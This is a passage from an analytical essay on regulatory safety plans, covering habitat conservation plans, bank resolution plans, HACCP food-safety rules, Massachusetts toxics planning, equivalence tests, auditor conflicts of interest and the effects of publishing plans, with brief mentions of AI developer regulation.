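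Opponents of a project can sue an agency that skips the statement, so the default is a credible threat. The substitute is harder to trust because the agency judges it, often knowing less about the project's effects than a full statement would have revealed. When Karkkainen wrote in 2006, courts disagreed about whether the promised protections had to be binding, and no rule required anyone to check afterwards whether they worked. He proposed that agencies monitor finished projects and correct protections that fail.

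In 2023 Congress made the default milder by limiting most statements to 150 pages and two years of work. The limits help projects that need a statement, but they also give agencies less reason to pay for protections to avoid one.

### Habitat plans and the promise of no surprises

The Endangered Species Act forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal. The government reads "take" to include habitat damage that kills or injures wildlife, for instance by disrupting its breeding or feeding, so the ban can stop a landowner from building houses or cutting timber.

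The exception to the Endangered Species Act's ban on harming protected species began with a housing project on San Bruno Mountain, south of San Francisco, where rare butterflies lived. A two-year study concluded that their habitat would disappear even if nobody built there, because a ban on harming it did not require anyone to maintain it. The developers offered to build on less of the land, clear invasive plants from the rest, replant what the butterflies needed and pay for the upkeep. The Fish and Wildlife Service liked the offer but had no power to accept it, so Congress amended the Act in 1982 to allow such agreements.

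A landowner can now apply for a permit to do some harm during a lawful activity. The application must include a habitat conservation plan that sets out the likely harm, the steps to reduce it, the money available and the alternatives the landowner considered. After public comment, the Service must decide whether the landowner will reduce the harm as far as practicable and can pay for the plan, and whether the species will keep roughly the same chance of survival and recovery. These conditions are looser than an equivalence test, which hardly any plan could pass because the prohibition allows no harm.

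For years few landowners applied, because a plan was expensive and approval uncertain, while someone who quietly cleared the land had a good chance of escaping notice. Under the exit condition, the default was severe but too unlikely to be imposed.

That changed in the 1990s, when Bruce Babbitt ran the Interior Department, which includes the Service. The California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, lived in scrubland that was rapidly turning into suburbs. Protecting it under the Act threatened construction across much of San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. Landowners, local officials and conservationists negotiated regional plans that set aside thousands of acres and restricted building around them. By September 2001, landowners across the country had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. The statute had allowed such plans since 1982, but now landowners could see that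 the government was prepared to enforce the prohibition. Some in southern California thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen accepts that the difference is small.

The Clinton administration also made the plans more attractive. Faced with bills in Congress that would have weakened the Act, it offered concessions that included a promise of "no surprises". According to *The Paradox of (Eco)Pragmatism* (Grodsky, 2003), a landowner with an approved plan would face no further obligations towards the species it covered. If the plan turned out to harm those species, the government would pay for any changes.

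The promise made leaving the default less risky, because a developer could borrow money and build without fearing new demands. But it also made the public, rather than the landowner, bear the cost of a bad forecast. After approval, the landowner had little reason to look for evidence that the plan was failing. Karkkainen's right to reopen failing arrangements would have the opposite effect.

This risk was serious because the plans often rested on too little information. In the late 1990s the ecologist Peter Kareiva and colleagues reviewed 43 of them in detail and found that planners generally used the data they had, but often lacked basic information about the species. The threat of the prohibition had led landowners to negotiate, but it had not made them or anyone else do enough research to judge what the landowners were agreeing to.

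Grodsky uses the Act's history to argue that a severe rule may become more workable over time. In 1978 the Supreme Court enforced the part of the Act that binds federal agencies against a nearly finished dam, to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded within months by creating a committee that could grant exemptions. The 1982 permits and the promise of no surprises softened the law further. Grodsky argues that landowners would never have offered to restore habitat unless the law had first forbidden them to damage it. The changes may also show that the original prohibitions were too harsh to last. The San Bruno developers' case supports both views. They offered to restore the habitat because the prohibition was strict, and Congress relaxed it so that they could carry out their offer.

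### Living wills for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest bank holding companies to write a plan for being wound up in bankruptcy without a public rescue. Regulators call it a resolution plan, and bankers call it a living will. Its public section describes the company's main businesses and general strategy for failure, and a confidential section gives only the regulators the details.

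If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both find that a plan is not credible, the company has to revise it. If it fails to correct the faults, the agencies may jointly impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements, or restrict its growth and activities. After two more years, they may order it to sell parts of its business. Unlike a dentist under Proposition 65, a bank is not subject to the default until both regulators have found fault with its plan.

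In April 2016 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve both rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave them until October to fix the problems. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Because the agencies didn't agree on these two plans, neither bank faced the threat of sanctions.

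Four of the five banks corrected their plans. Wells Fargo's corrections were inadequate, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They also threatened to cap the size of its non-bank business if it had not improved its plan by the end of March. Wells Fargo submitted a better plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017. The sanction appears to have worked, although an ongoing scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission gave the bank another reason to satisfy its regulators.

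None of the three large American banks that failed in 2023 belonged to a company that had to file a Dodd-Frank plan. Signature Bank and First Republic had no holding company. Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had about $210 billion in assets, but Congress had raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, and regulators had chosen not to require plans from companies like it. Silicon Valley Bank itself filed its first plan under a separate FDIC rule for banks in December 2022, three months before it collapsed. The government then guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including amounts above the insurance limit.

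Credit Suisse, which nearly failed in the same month, did have a full resolution plan, prepared under Swiss law. But the Swiss government feared that using it would unsettle markets, and arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead.

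## Why a firm writes a safety plan and when it carries it out

A safety plan protects people only if the firm carries it out, and the firm will take the costly measures in it only if doing nothing would cost more. John Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation addresses this problem by making a firm's own rules legally binding.

### Company rules with the force of law

Under Braithwaite's proposal, the government orders each company to write rules for the risks of its own business. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment on the draft. The agency then approves the rules or, if they are too lax, sends them back for revision. It cannot approve rules that fall below the minimum standards in legislation.

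The company has to do most of the enforcement itself. It sets up an internal compliance group, which inspects the company's operations and recommends discipline for people who break the rules. Government inspectors mainly check that the group is independent and tough enough, partly by looking at how many offenders the company has punished. If managers overrule the group, its director has to tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The company can also be prosecuted for breaking the approved rules, which its own staff wrote.

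Under Braithwaite's scheme, the group's routine reports stay confidential as long as managers follow its advice and do not ignore violations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had faced a similar question about confidentiality when it required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality units. Manufacturers objected that staff would stop writing frank reports if officials and consumer groups could read them, and the FDA agreed not to ask for the reports in routine inspections.

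His main argument for the scheme is that insiders find more problems than government inspectors do. He visited the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year, usually three at a time, and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Insiders can also set traps. A quality manager at one company suspected that when laboratory staff measured a drug at 80 percent of its proper strength, they assumed the test was wrong and recorded 100. The manager began slipping weak samples in among the normal ones to see whether the staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do.

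Braithwaite also expects a company's own rules to be easier to enforce, because they need to fit only one company. Many countries require accounts to be "true and fair", a phrase so vague that an accused company can usually find an accountant to defend its methods. Yet no single detailed standard would suit both a bank and a small workshop. If each company writes detailed accounting rules and the agency approves them, a prosecutor only has to show that the company broke them. Managers may also find it harder to dismiss their own rules as foolish.

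Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982, although no law combined them all. American coal mine operators could write their own plans for supporting the roof, subject to approval. After a roof fall at the Vanhoose Coal Company killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules.

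Braithwaite also uses the mines as evidence that an agency can approve separate rules for thousands of companies. Mine-safety officials needed only a couple of working days for most plans, and about 90 percent of dust-control plans were little more than completed questionnaires. An innovative plan could take up to 30 days of staff time. However, an agency that mostly processes forms may miss a plan that needs careful review. Braithwaite partly blames the crash of an Air New Zealand aircraft in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, on officials who did not examine an unusual route closely enough.

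Braithwaite concedes other weaknesses. Company lawyers will study the draft more closely than any official and slip in provisions whose effect the agency misses. He has no satisfactory answer to this, beyond saying that businesses find ways round every kind of rule. The law also cannot guarantee that the compliance group stays independent, because managers who dare not overrule it openly may cut its budget or refuse its travel requests. Small companies could not support such a group and would still need government inspectors.

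Many readers of Braithwaite's early drafts doubted that any compliance group could be independent. He replied that he had seen such groups in the drug industry win arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. But he found the most thorough internal inspections at the more reputable companies. A company that sets up a group only because the law requires it has more reason to keep it weak.

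In later work, Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt regulation unless some third party takes part alongside the state and business. Local miners had already played that role when their protests forced the agency to withdraw its approval of some roof plans. Scott writes in *The regulatory state and beyond* that governments have made only limited use of enforced self-regulation. Scholars have since developed it into meta-regulation, in which the state observes and steers firms' efforts to regulate themselves. Meta-regulation also requires considerable expertise from the state.

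### What a plan contains

The American meat rules of 1996 use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method that food regulators around the world have adopted. Coglianese and Lazer describe what HACCP requires, and a hypothetical plant that sells cooked chicken pieces can illustrate each step.

The managers first draw a flow chart of each step the chicken goes through after it arrives, from cold storage through cutting, cooking and chilling to packing. For each step, they list what could sicken or injure a customer and how likely each hazard is. Raw chicken can carry salmonella, a worn blade can shed metal, and bacteria can multiply in cooked meat that cools too slowly.

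The managers then identify the critical control points, which are the steps where the plant can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is a critical control point for salmonella, but cutting is not, since nothing at that step kills bacteria. Each critical control point needs a limit, which the rules let the plant choose. For cooking, the managers decide that the centre of the thickest piece must reach 74°C.

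The plan also says how the staff will monitor the limit. Every half hour, a worker measures and records the temperature of the thickest piece. At 11.00 one morning the reading is 69°C, which is below the limit, so the worker follows the plan's instructions for correcting a failure. The plant stops the line and holds back everything cooked since the last good reading at 10.30. An engineer finds that the conveyor is carrying the chicken through the oven too fast, slows it down, confirms that the temperature is back above the limit and fits a lock to the speed control. The plant recooks the held chicken or destroys it.

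The managers also have to check that the plan itself works, for instance by testing the thermometer every week and sending samples to a laboratory. They keep records of the hazards, limits, readings and corrections, and government inspectors may read them.

Laboratory tests could not replace the plan, because the plant can test only a few pieces and may have to ship fresh food before the results come back. Measuring the harm directly is costly, but any worker can check the oven temperature immediately. Checking the temperature also makes a breach easy to recognise, as Braithwaite hoped company rules would. The Department of Agriculture supplements the plan with testing and has its own standards for salmonella and *E. coli*.

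Chemical plants have to write similar plans. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and in 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its process safety management rule. A firm must analyse what could go wrong in each process that involves a highly hazardous chemical, rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and any past incidents, and then identify ways to make them safer. It must also write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, certify them every year and audit its compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule to protect people outside the plant, and a firm can satisfy both with a single management system.

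### Two decisions, two penalties

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to write a plan and later decides whether to carry it out. Planning costs the firm Cp. Carrying out the plan gives it a payoff M, what it gains minus what it spends. The firm learns M only by planning, so beforehand it has to rely on the expected payoff, E(M).

The law can add a penalty at each stage. P1 is the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 is the expected penalty for writing a plan and not carrying it out. If a firm has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, for example, a $600,000 fine is an expected penalty of $60,000.

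Without penalties, the firm will plan if E(M) is greater than Cp. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a process that saves $1 million, and a 90 percent chance that it will find only processes that save nothing or lose money. The firm can ignore a process that would lose money, so E(M) is 10 percent of $1 million, or $100,000. The firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

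Now suppose that planning costs $150,000. The firm will not plan voluntarily, because it expects to lose $50,000. It will plan if P1 is more than $50,000, so the $600,000 fine is enough. Forcing it to plan makes sense only if the public's expected gain exceeds the firm's expected loss. If the plan uncovers the $1 million saving, the firm will adopt the new process without further pressure.

When the firm makes the second decision, it knows M and has already spent Cp, so only M and P2 matter. Suppose planning has revealed a safer process that would cost the firm $300,000 more than it saves but would prevent $1 million of harm to the neighbours. The firm will adopt it only if P2 is more than $300,000.

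The two decisions give four scenarios.

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: E(M) > Cp | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| B | No: E(M) < Cp | Yes: M > 0 | A plan |
| C | Yes: E(M) > Cp | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| D | No: E(M) < Cp | No: M < 0 | Both |

Voluntary programmes such as the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme assume scenario A. Many firms have followed its guidelines without being legally required to, although some may do so only for the publicity. In scenario B, the firm would gain from planning but does not expect to. The government can penalise the firm for not planning, or make planning cheaper by providing training and advice.

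Scenario C applies to a firm that starts planning in the hope of saving money and finds that the useful measures cost more than they bring in. A law that only made firms carry out their plans would discourage them from planning, so in practice such a law also has to require some planning.

Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common, and food safety is an example. A plant has some reason to avoid making its customers ill, but people can seldom trace an illness to a particular plant, so the plant bears only some of the consequences of its mistakes. The HACCP rules therefore require plants both to write plans and to carry them out.

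A regulator usually cannot tell which scenario a firm is in, because even the firm does not know M until it has planned. One plan can also contain some measures that pay and others that don't. A regulator that assumes scenario B may only need to check that the firm made a serious effort, for instance by hiring trained people and studying the causes of its hazards. If the firm is really in scenario D, that check is not enough, because the firm will write whatever plan costs it least, or write a good one and not carry it out.

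In the model, a harsh default that applies to firms without an acceptable plan works as P1. It adds nothing to P2 unless a firm that neglects its plan has to face the default again. Enforced self-regulation punishes firms both for having no rules and for breaking them, and Braithwaite suggests heavier penalties for having none. The heavier penalty is needed because a firm that expects to break its rules pays Cp + P2 if it writes them and P1 if it does not. If planning costs $100,000 and P2 is $300,000, such a firm will write rules only if P1 is more than $400,000.

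### A law that requires only the plan

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is based on scenario B, since firms must plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but need not carry out their plans. The state's Department of Environmental Protection, MassDEP, explains that the Act covers firms in certain industries, including manufacturing, that have at least ten full-time workers and use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. The threshold is usually 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the firm makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways, such as for cleaning. More dangerous chemicals have much lower thresholds.

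The Massachusetts General Court, the state legislature, set out the planning rules in *Section 11*. For each production unit, the firm's plan must analyse how much of each chemical the unit uses, wastes and emits, and evaluate technologies, procedures and training that could reduce use of the chemical. The plan must also list the measures the firm intends to adopt, with their costs, expected savings and a timetable. Six months before the plan is due, the firm must tell all its employees about it and ask for their suggestions.

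A senior manager must vouch for the plan's accuracy, according to *Developing TUR Plans* from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), which trains firms and planners under the Act. A state-certified planner must also sign, and may be one of the firm's own employees. The full plan stays at the plant, where state inspectors can ask to see it. The public can read only a summary, which gives past and projected changes in the plant-wide use of each chemical.

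In the model, P1 is above zero because MassDEP can fine a firm that does not plan, while P2 is zero. In practice, P1 seems to have been small. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program's *Massachusetts is Cleaner & Safer*, a progress report from the 1990s, counts more than 500 enforcement actions under the Act and just over $100,000 in penalties. The average of about $200 per action was probably less than the cost of a serious plan, although some firms may have feared a larger fine.

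The state also made planning cheaper. Part of the annual fee that firms pay under the Act funds an office that gives them free, confidential technical advice. Over five years its staff made more than 1,400 visits to over 600 facilities. The Cranston Print Works, which prints cotton fabrics, asked the office for ideas early in its planning and later replaced the sulphuric acid in its wastewater treatment with carbon dioxide. The new equipment cost about $93,000 and saved at least $73,000 a year, paying for itself in about 15 months. Successes like this one show that some firms still had profitable changes to find, though the progress report naturally features such cases.

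Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified in their plans. The figure comes from Becker and Geiser's *Evaluating Progress* (1997), an evaluation that the agencies in charge of the programme organised, with independent contractors for the main studies. It is good evidence that firms will carry out some measures voluntarily. It is weaker evidence of how much they did, because a firm that adopted one cheap measure and dropped ten expensive ones still counts towards the 80 percent. Some firms might also have made the same changes without the Act.

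*Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey 2011) reports a later survey, answered by 196 of the 561 facilities that the Act covered in 2006. Massey works at TURI, which paid for the survey, and the facilities that replied may have been keener than the rest. Of those that replied, 39 percent had made a capital investment because of a toxics project since 2000. A third of the investments cost less than $10,000, and about three-quarters cost less than $100,000. About 41 percent of facilities reported financial savings, compared with 67 percent in the 1997 survey.

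The decline is consistent with firms adopting the profitable measures first. Seventy percent of the facilities said they always or usually found new options when they wrote their first plan, but most found planning less useful as they repeated it. Massey cites a 2004 warning by the researchers O'Rourke and Lee that the programme could reach a plateau, where willing firms have run out of ideas and the rest keep filing plans without acting on them. In 2006 the legislature gave experienced firms an alternative. After a first plan and two updates, a firm may sometimes plan to save energy, water or materials instead, or it may adopt a broader environmental management system.

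In Massey's survey, 62 percent of facilities said technical problems had stopped projects, 55 percent cited cost and 49 percent cited worries about product quality. One plant that coats metal with zinc tried a purer grade containing less lead. The coating came out so badly that the managers went back to the old zinc, which is about 1 percent lead, until they could find another solution.

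## How a plan is judged: model plans, approval and outside audit

A firm required to write and follow a safety plan can still write a poor one. Whoever judges the plan needs something to compare it with, so regulators often publish a model plan and apply an equivalence test to firms that depart from it.

### The equivalence test in use

American fish processors have had to write HACCP plans since December 1997. FDA's *Fish and Fishery Products Hazards and Controls Guide* lists the hazards likely to occur in each species and type of product, with suggested controls. A processor that follows the guide will probably have an acceptable plan, but it does not have to follow it. In the second edition, FDA allowed other controls "as long as they provide an equivalent level of assurance of safety".

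Histamine, one of the hazards in the guide, can form in fish such as tuna and mackerel if they stay warm after they die. It causes itching and headaches, and cooking does not destroy it. The second edition gives processors two examples of how to control it. They can check the boat's records to see how quickly the crew chilled the catch, or they can test samples for histamine, one fish per ton if the fish weigh at least 20 pounds each. A processor that wanted to test fewer fish would need evidence that it could still find a bad batch.

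FDA has since softened the wording. Coglianese and Lazer quote the 2001 edition, which put the burden on processors who use other controls to establish scientifically that those controls are adequate. The corresponding passage in FDA's *Fish and Fishery Products Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2022) no longer mentions equivalence, only compliance with food safety law. It says that processors "should" establish the adequacy of their controls, and FDA defines "should" in the document as a recommendation. A firm without evidence may still fail an inspection, because the regulation requires a plan that controls the likely hazards.

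New York State uses the equivalence test in its employment law. Since October 2018, every employer has had to adopt the state's model policy against sexual harassment or write one that equals or exceeds the model's minimum standards. These include a complaint form and a procedure for investigating complaints promptly and confidentially. The state's HERO Act of 2021 applies the same test to plans for preventing the spread of airborne disease at work. The labor department published a general model plan and others for particular industries. An employer that writes its own plan has to agree on it with the union or, if there is no union, involve its employees in writing it.

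The HERO Act also has separate penalties for the two decisions in Coglianese and Lazer's model. An employer can face a penalty of at least $50 a day for having no plan, and $1,000 to $10,000 for not following its plan. Employers must put their plans into effect only while the state health commissioner considers a disease a serious risk, as the commissioner did with Covid-19 from September 2021 to March 2022.

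In Britain, the model matters most in court. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the national safety regulator can approve codes of practice that explain how to meet a general legal duty. Failing to follow a code is not itself an offence. But if prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow a relevant part of one, the court will treat the duty as broken unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way. Suppose a code advises hotels to kill bacteria in their pipes with hot water, and one hotel uses a chemical instead. If guests fall ill and the hotel is prosecuted, it has to prove that its chemical treatment met the duty once prosecutors have shown that it did not follow the code.

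Canada once rewarded fish importers that passed an equivalence test by letting them move shipments without waiting for an inspector. Under the Fish Inspection Regulations (Justice Canada, 2015), an ordinary importer could not move a shipment until an inspector had passed it, said that no inspection was necessary or given permission to move it elsewhere. To get the special licence that lifted this restriction, an importer needed a quality programme that met the requirements in the inspection agency's manual, and had to keep evidence that its standards and tests were at least equivalent to the agency's own. It sent the agency its test results every six months and could lose the licence if it did not run the programme properly.

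The Canadian scheme had most of the features of the hypothetical solvent plant example. Importers faced a delay by default, which is costly for anyone selling fresh fish, but they could avoid it by writing a plan that passed comparison with an official model. However, the regulations did not require importers to publish their programmes.

### What firms and inspectors do with a model

A model plan saves small firms a lot of work. The owner of a café in New York can download the state's model harassment policy, fill in the blanks and hand it to the staff without hiring a lawyer. Inspectors save time too, since they can look for where a plan differs from the model. A firm that bears the burden of proof also has to explain those differences, and the regulator may learn of a weakness in the model from the explanation.

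But a firm that copies the model plan may never study its own risks, and getting firms to do that is the main reason for requiring plans. FDA warns processors that its guide is no substitute for analysing their own hazards. If they all rely on it, their plans will have the same gaps.

Methylmercury, for example, is a poison that builds up in large fish and can damage a child's brain before birth. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001) that FDA's guide did not treat it as a likely hazard. A plan could therefore meet all of FDA's requirements without mentioning it. Yet nine of the 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish that FDA tested in 1998 and 1999 reached or exceeded its limit for methylmercury. FDA officials had deliberately left it out and advised firms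 and inspectors not to list it. They reasoned that most commercial fish contain very little of it and that people seldom eat shark or swordfish, although the agency was warning pregnant women not to eat either fish.

Copying is also the safest choice for a firm that wants to avoid arguments with officials. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat voluntary guidance as binding and so lose the flexibility the law gives them. FDA intends officials to use its guide to evaluate plans, so a processor that departs from the guide can expect questions that a competitor who copied it will not get.

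Suppose a smokehouse could save $4,000 a year by smoking salmon differently, but would have to pay a laboratory $30,000 to show that the new method was safe. Recovering that cost would take seven and a half years, so the owner will probably follow the guide. The burden of proof that stops firms from weakening their plans can also stop them from improving their methods. A trade association could reduce this problem by splitting the cost of one study among its members, which would come to $600 each for 50 smokehouses.

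Model plans also go out of date. FDA's second edition allowed a crew up to 12 hours to put most smaller fish on ice if the weather was not too hot. In 2011 the agency cut this to nine hours, unless the crew had gutted the fish first or the fish had stayed in cold water after they died. A processor still using a plan copied from the second edition could be accepting fish that FDA now considers unsafe. The 2022 edition has new material on several subjects, but its histamine advice still dates from 2011. New York first revised its harassment model in 2023, after nearly five years, partly to cover remote work. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers faces a difficulty here, because technologies that change every few months need much more frequent revisions.

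### Approval before use or checks afterwards

Coglianese and Lazer describe three ways for a regulator to review plans. It can require firms to get approval before they use a plan, require them to file the plan without needing approval, or look at the plan only during an inspection or after an accident.

They give three reasons for the regulator to get involved early. The law may not be able to define a good plan clearly in advance, in which case firms need to know what officials will accept. Some firms may hide awkward data or treat planning as paperwork, which is harder when an official asks questions from the start. Officials who have seen many plants can also give each new one useful advice. The main argument against early review is that the regulator has to read every plan and still inspect the plants later.

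The United States and Canada made different choices for fish, which GAO compared in 2001.

| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Firms must register with the regulator | No | Yes |
| Firms must write down their hazard analysis | No | Yes |
| Regulator reviews the plan before use | No | Yes |
| Firms must have HACCP training | Yes | No |
| Inspections | At least once a year | Every three months |

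Coglianese and Lazer think the difference comes mainly from money, because FDA had too few staff for the plants it oversaw and its Canadian counterpart was better funded. GAO did not test whether Canadian fish was safer as a result. Canada has since replaced these rules with broader food regulations, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency now tells fish companies to check their older plans against the new requirements.

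The American results show that many plans can be missing or deficient when nobody reviews them in advance. In 1999 FDA inspected 2,470 fish products that needed a HACCP plan, and 542 of them had none. Of the 1,928 existing plans, 1,080 had serious deficiencies. Only about a third of the products therefore had a sound plan in the second year after HACCP became compulsory. FDA replied that its standard was demanding, since a plan had to get all five main components right. It added that the share of plans that passed had risen from 31 percent in 1998 to 44 percent in 1999. But some of the faults were dangerous. Forty percent of plans for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood did not set adequate time and temperature limits, which could let listeria survive.

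The inspections were also weak. GAO estimated from a sample of inspection records in three FDA districts that in 48 percent of cases, plus or minus 14 percentage points, plants were not processing the chosen product on the day of the visit. The inspector could then only read the paperwork. FDA's manual recommended a second visit, but district officials said they lacked the staff. Coglianese and Lazer point out that occasional visits may be enough to check whether a firm has installed a refrigerator, but not whether its workers keep their tables clean every day. To check daily practices, inspectors have to rely on the firm's own records, and a firm has little reason to record its failures.

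When inspectors did find serious faults, FDA was slow to act. Its headquarters was supposed to approve a warning letter within 15 working days of a district's request. In 2000 it took 73 days on average, and the firm could keep selling fish in the meantime.

Even a duty to file plans would have helped FDA, which read plans only during inspections and so could not see those of firms it did not know about. Most seafood firms did not have to register, so officials looked for them in telephone directories, newspapers and trade magazines. They had found about 3,600, but officials and industry representatives believed there were more.

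The Department of Agriculture had far more inspectors than FDA, about 7,500 for some 5,000 meat and poultry plants, and they visited every day. But according to GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), the department did not expect them to judge whether a HACCP plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the training. In 55 percent of plants, they recorded no HACCP violations during the 2001 fiscal year. This surprised department officials, one of whom suggested that inspectors who found nothing for a whole year might not understand what they were supposed to check.

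Closer reviews suggest that this official had a point. The department sent expert teams to 47 plants and found significant violations in the plans of 44. Fifteen of the 47 had not listed the germ that prompted the review as a likely hazard. The department had chosen these plants because they already seemed risky, often after repeated failures in salmonella tests, so the result is weak evidence about the average plant. The reviews are better evidence about the regular inspectors. The experts found serious problems in how 43 plants were carrying out HACCP, and at ten of those plants the regular inspectors had recorded no violation in the previous 12 months.

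The department began hiring specialists to review the science in every plan, but by May 2002 it had only 32 of the 500 or so that one official thought it might need. The district office in Albany, New York, had five specialists for more than 800 plants and expected the reviews to take another two to five years. The office in Alameda, California, had two for more than 500 plants and expected to need at least four years.

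Requiring prior approval would have shifted the burden of the specialist shortage from consumers to plants. New plants would have had to wait for permission to open, and existing ones for permission to change their methods. Without prior approval, consumers ate meat from plants whose plans no specialist had read. Going without prior approval may be tolerable if early mistakes are small and the regulator can correct them, but it is a poor choice if the first failure could be a disaster.

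A regulator can reduce the backlog by concentrating on firms whose plans depart from the model, much as American mine-safety officials spent most of their time on innovative plans. Someone still has to check that the model suits the firm. If a processor that sells smoked salmon copies a model plan for frozen cod, its plan will match the model but omit the hazards specific to smoked salmon.

### Auditors and the firms that pay them

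Regulators with too few experts often turn to outside auditors. Coglianese and Lazer note that an auditor who specialises in one kind of plant may understand it better than a general inspector. Even voluntary audits can help the agency decide which firms to visit first, because those that decline are probably riskier. In a 2004 follow-up on imported seafood, GAO discussed using third-party inspectors to supplement FDA's own.

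Similar proposals exist for AI companies, and Illinois has made independent audits compulsory for large developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, outline three schemes to protect AI systems from theft and misuse. Under the strictest, government officials would approve each developer's security plan and inspect the developer. The other two would use outside assessors, in one case before federal agencies could use a developer's systems and in the other before an industry body issued a certificate. The researchers expect the strictest scheme to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden on developers, a judgement they based on interviews and the experience of seven other security regimes.

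An outside auditor has a conflict of interest if the firm it audits chooses and pays it. Firms can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, so auditors have a reason to overlook problems. The regulator then has to find out whether the firm broke the rules and, if it did, whether the auditor should have noticed. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) mention the accounting scandals of the time as a warning.

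A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this conflict matters. Gujarat requires factories in highly polluting industries to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board for two years to test a different arrangement.

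The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new arrangement, in which they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. The other factories went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Independent engineers later visited some of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

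Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys, but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

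The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

This is strong evidence that the way a regulator selects, pays and checks auditors can affect the harm itself as well as the reports. But the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that adopted only one of them might get a much smaller effect. Someone also has to pay the auditors, though a regulator could charge firms a standard fee and choose the auditors itself.

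This arrangement would be harder to apply to safety plans. An engineer who measures the same chimney soon after an honest auditor should get a similar number. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a plan has missed an important hazard, so a regulator cannot cut an auditor's pay every time another expert reaches a different conclusion. The regulator can still send someone to repeat the parts of the audit that leave less room for opinion, such as checking whether the oven was as hot as the firm recorded.

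## Publishing the plan and holding the firm to it

When a law makes a firm publish its safety plan, workers, neighbours, journalists and competitors can read it, not just inspectors. Residents can compare one plant's safeguards with another's. Regulators can add good ideas from one firm's plan to the model plan, and rivals can copy them. Readers can also notice when a firm doesn't follow its plan. If the plan requires air samples on every shift, a night worker who has never seen anyone take one knows that something is wrong.

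Plans are much easier to compare when they are all in one place. According to the consultancy Primatech, EPA has argued for publishing chemical plants' data centrally because people who live near many plants should not have to ask each one for it.

However, managers write a plan knowing who will read it, and if the law also makes the plan binding, breaking any promise in it is a violation.

### Why firms look less and promise less

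In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a 10 percent chance of saving $1 million makes planning worth $100,000 to a firm, before the cost of the planning itself. They then add a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff becomes

10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000.

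A firm free to choose will now refuse to plan, even if planning costs nothing. The public loses both the measure the regulator wanted and the cheaper process the firm would have adopted voluntarily.

A legal duty to plan makes a firm start looking for safety measures, but its managers still have a reason to stop before they find an expensive one, or to leave it out of the plan. If they leave out a measure that costs $2 million, and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering the omission, the firm risks having to pay the $2 million plus a fine. Hiding the measure saves money on average unless the fine is at least $8 million, because a one-in-five chance of paying $10 million has an expected cost of $2 million. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an insider would recognise are the main reason for asking firms to plan, and also the easiest for firms to hide.

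Publication makes a binding plan riskier for the firm because more people can spot a breach. Suppose the managers of a chemical plant plan to test its gas detectors every month, but expect to miss two tests a year because of breakdowns and holidays. The fine is $50,000 for each missed test. If only inspectors read the plan, and they detect 10% of missed tests, promising monthly tests costs the firm an average of $10,000 a year in fines. If staff and neighbours read it too, and 40% of missed tests are detected, the average rises to $40,000.

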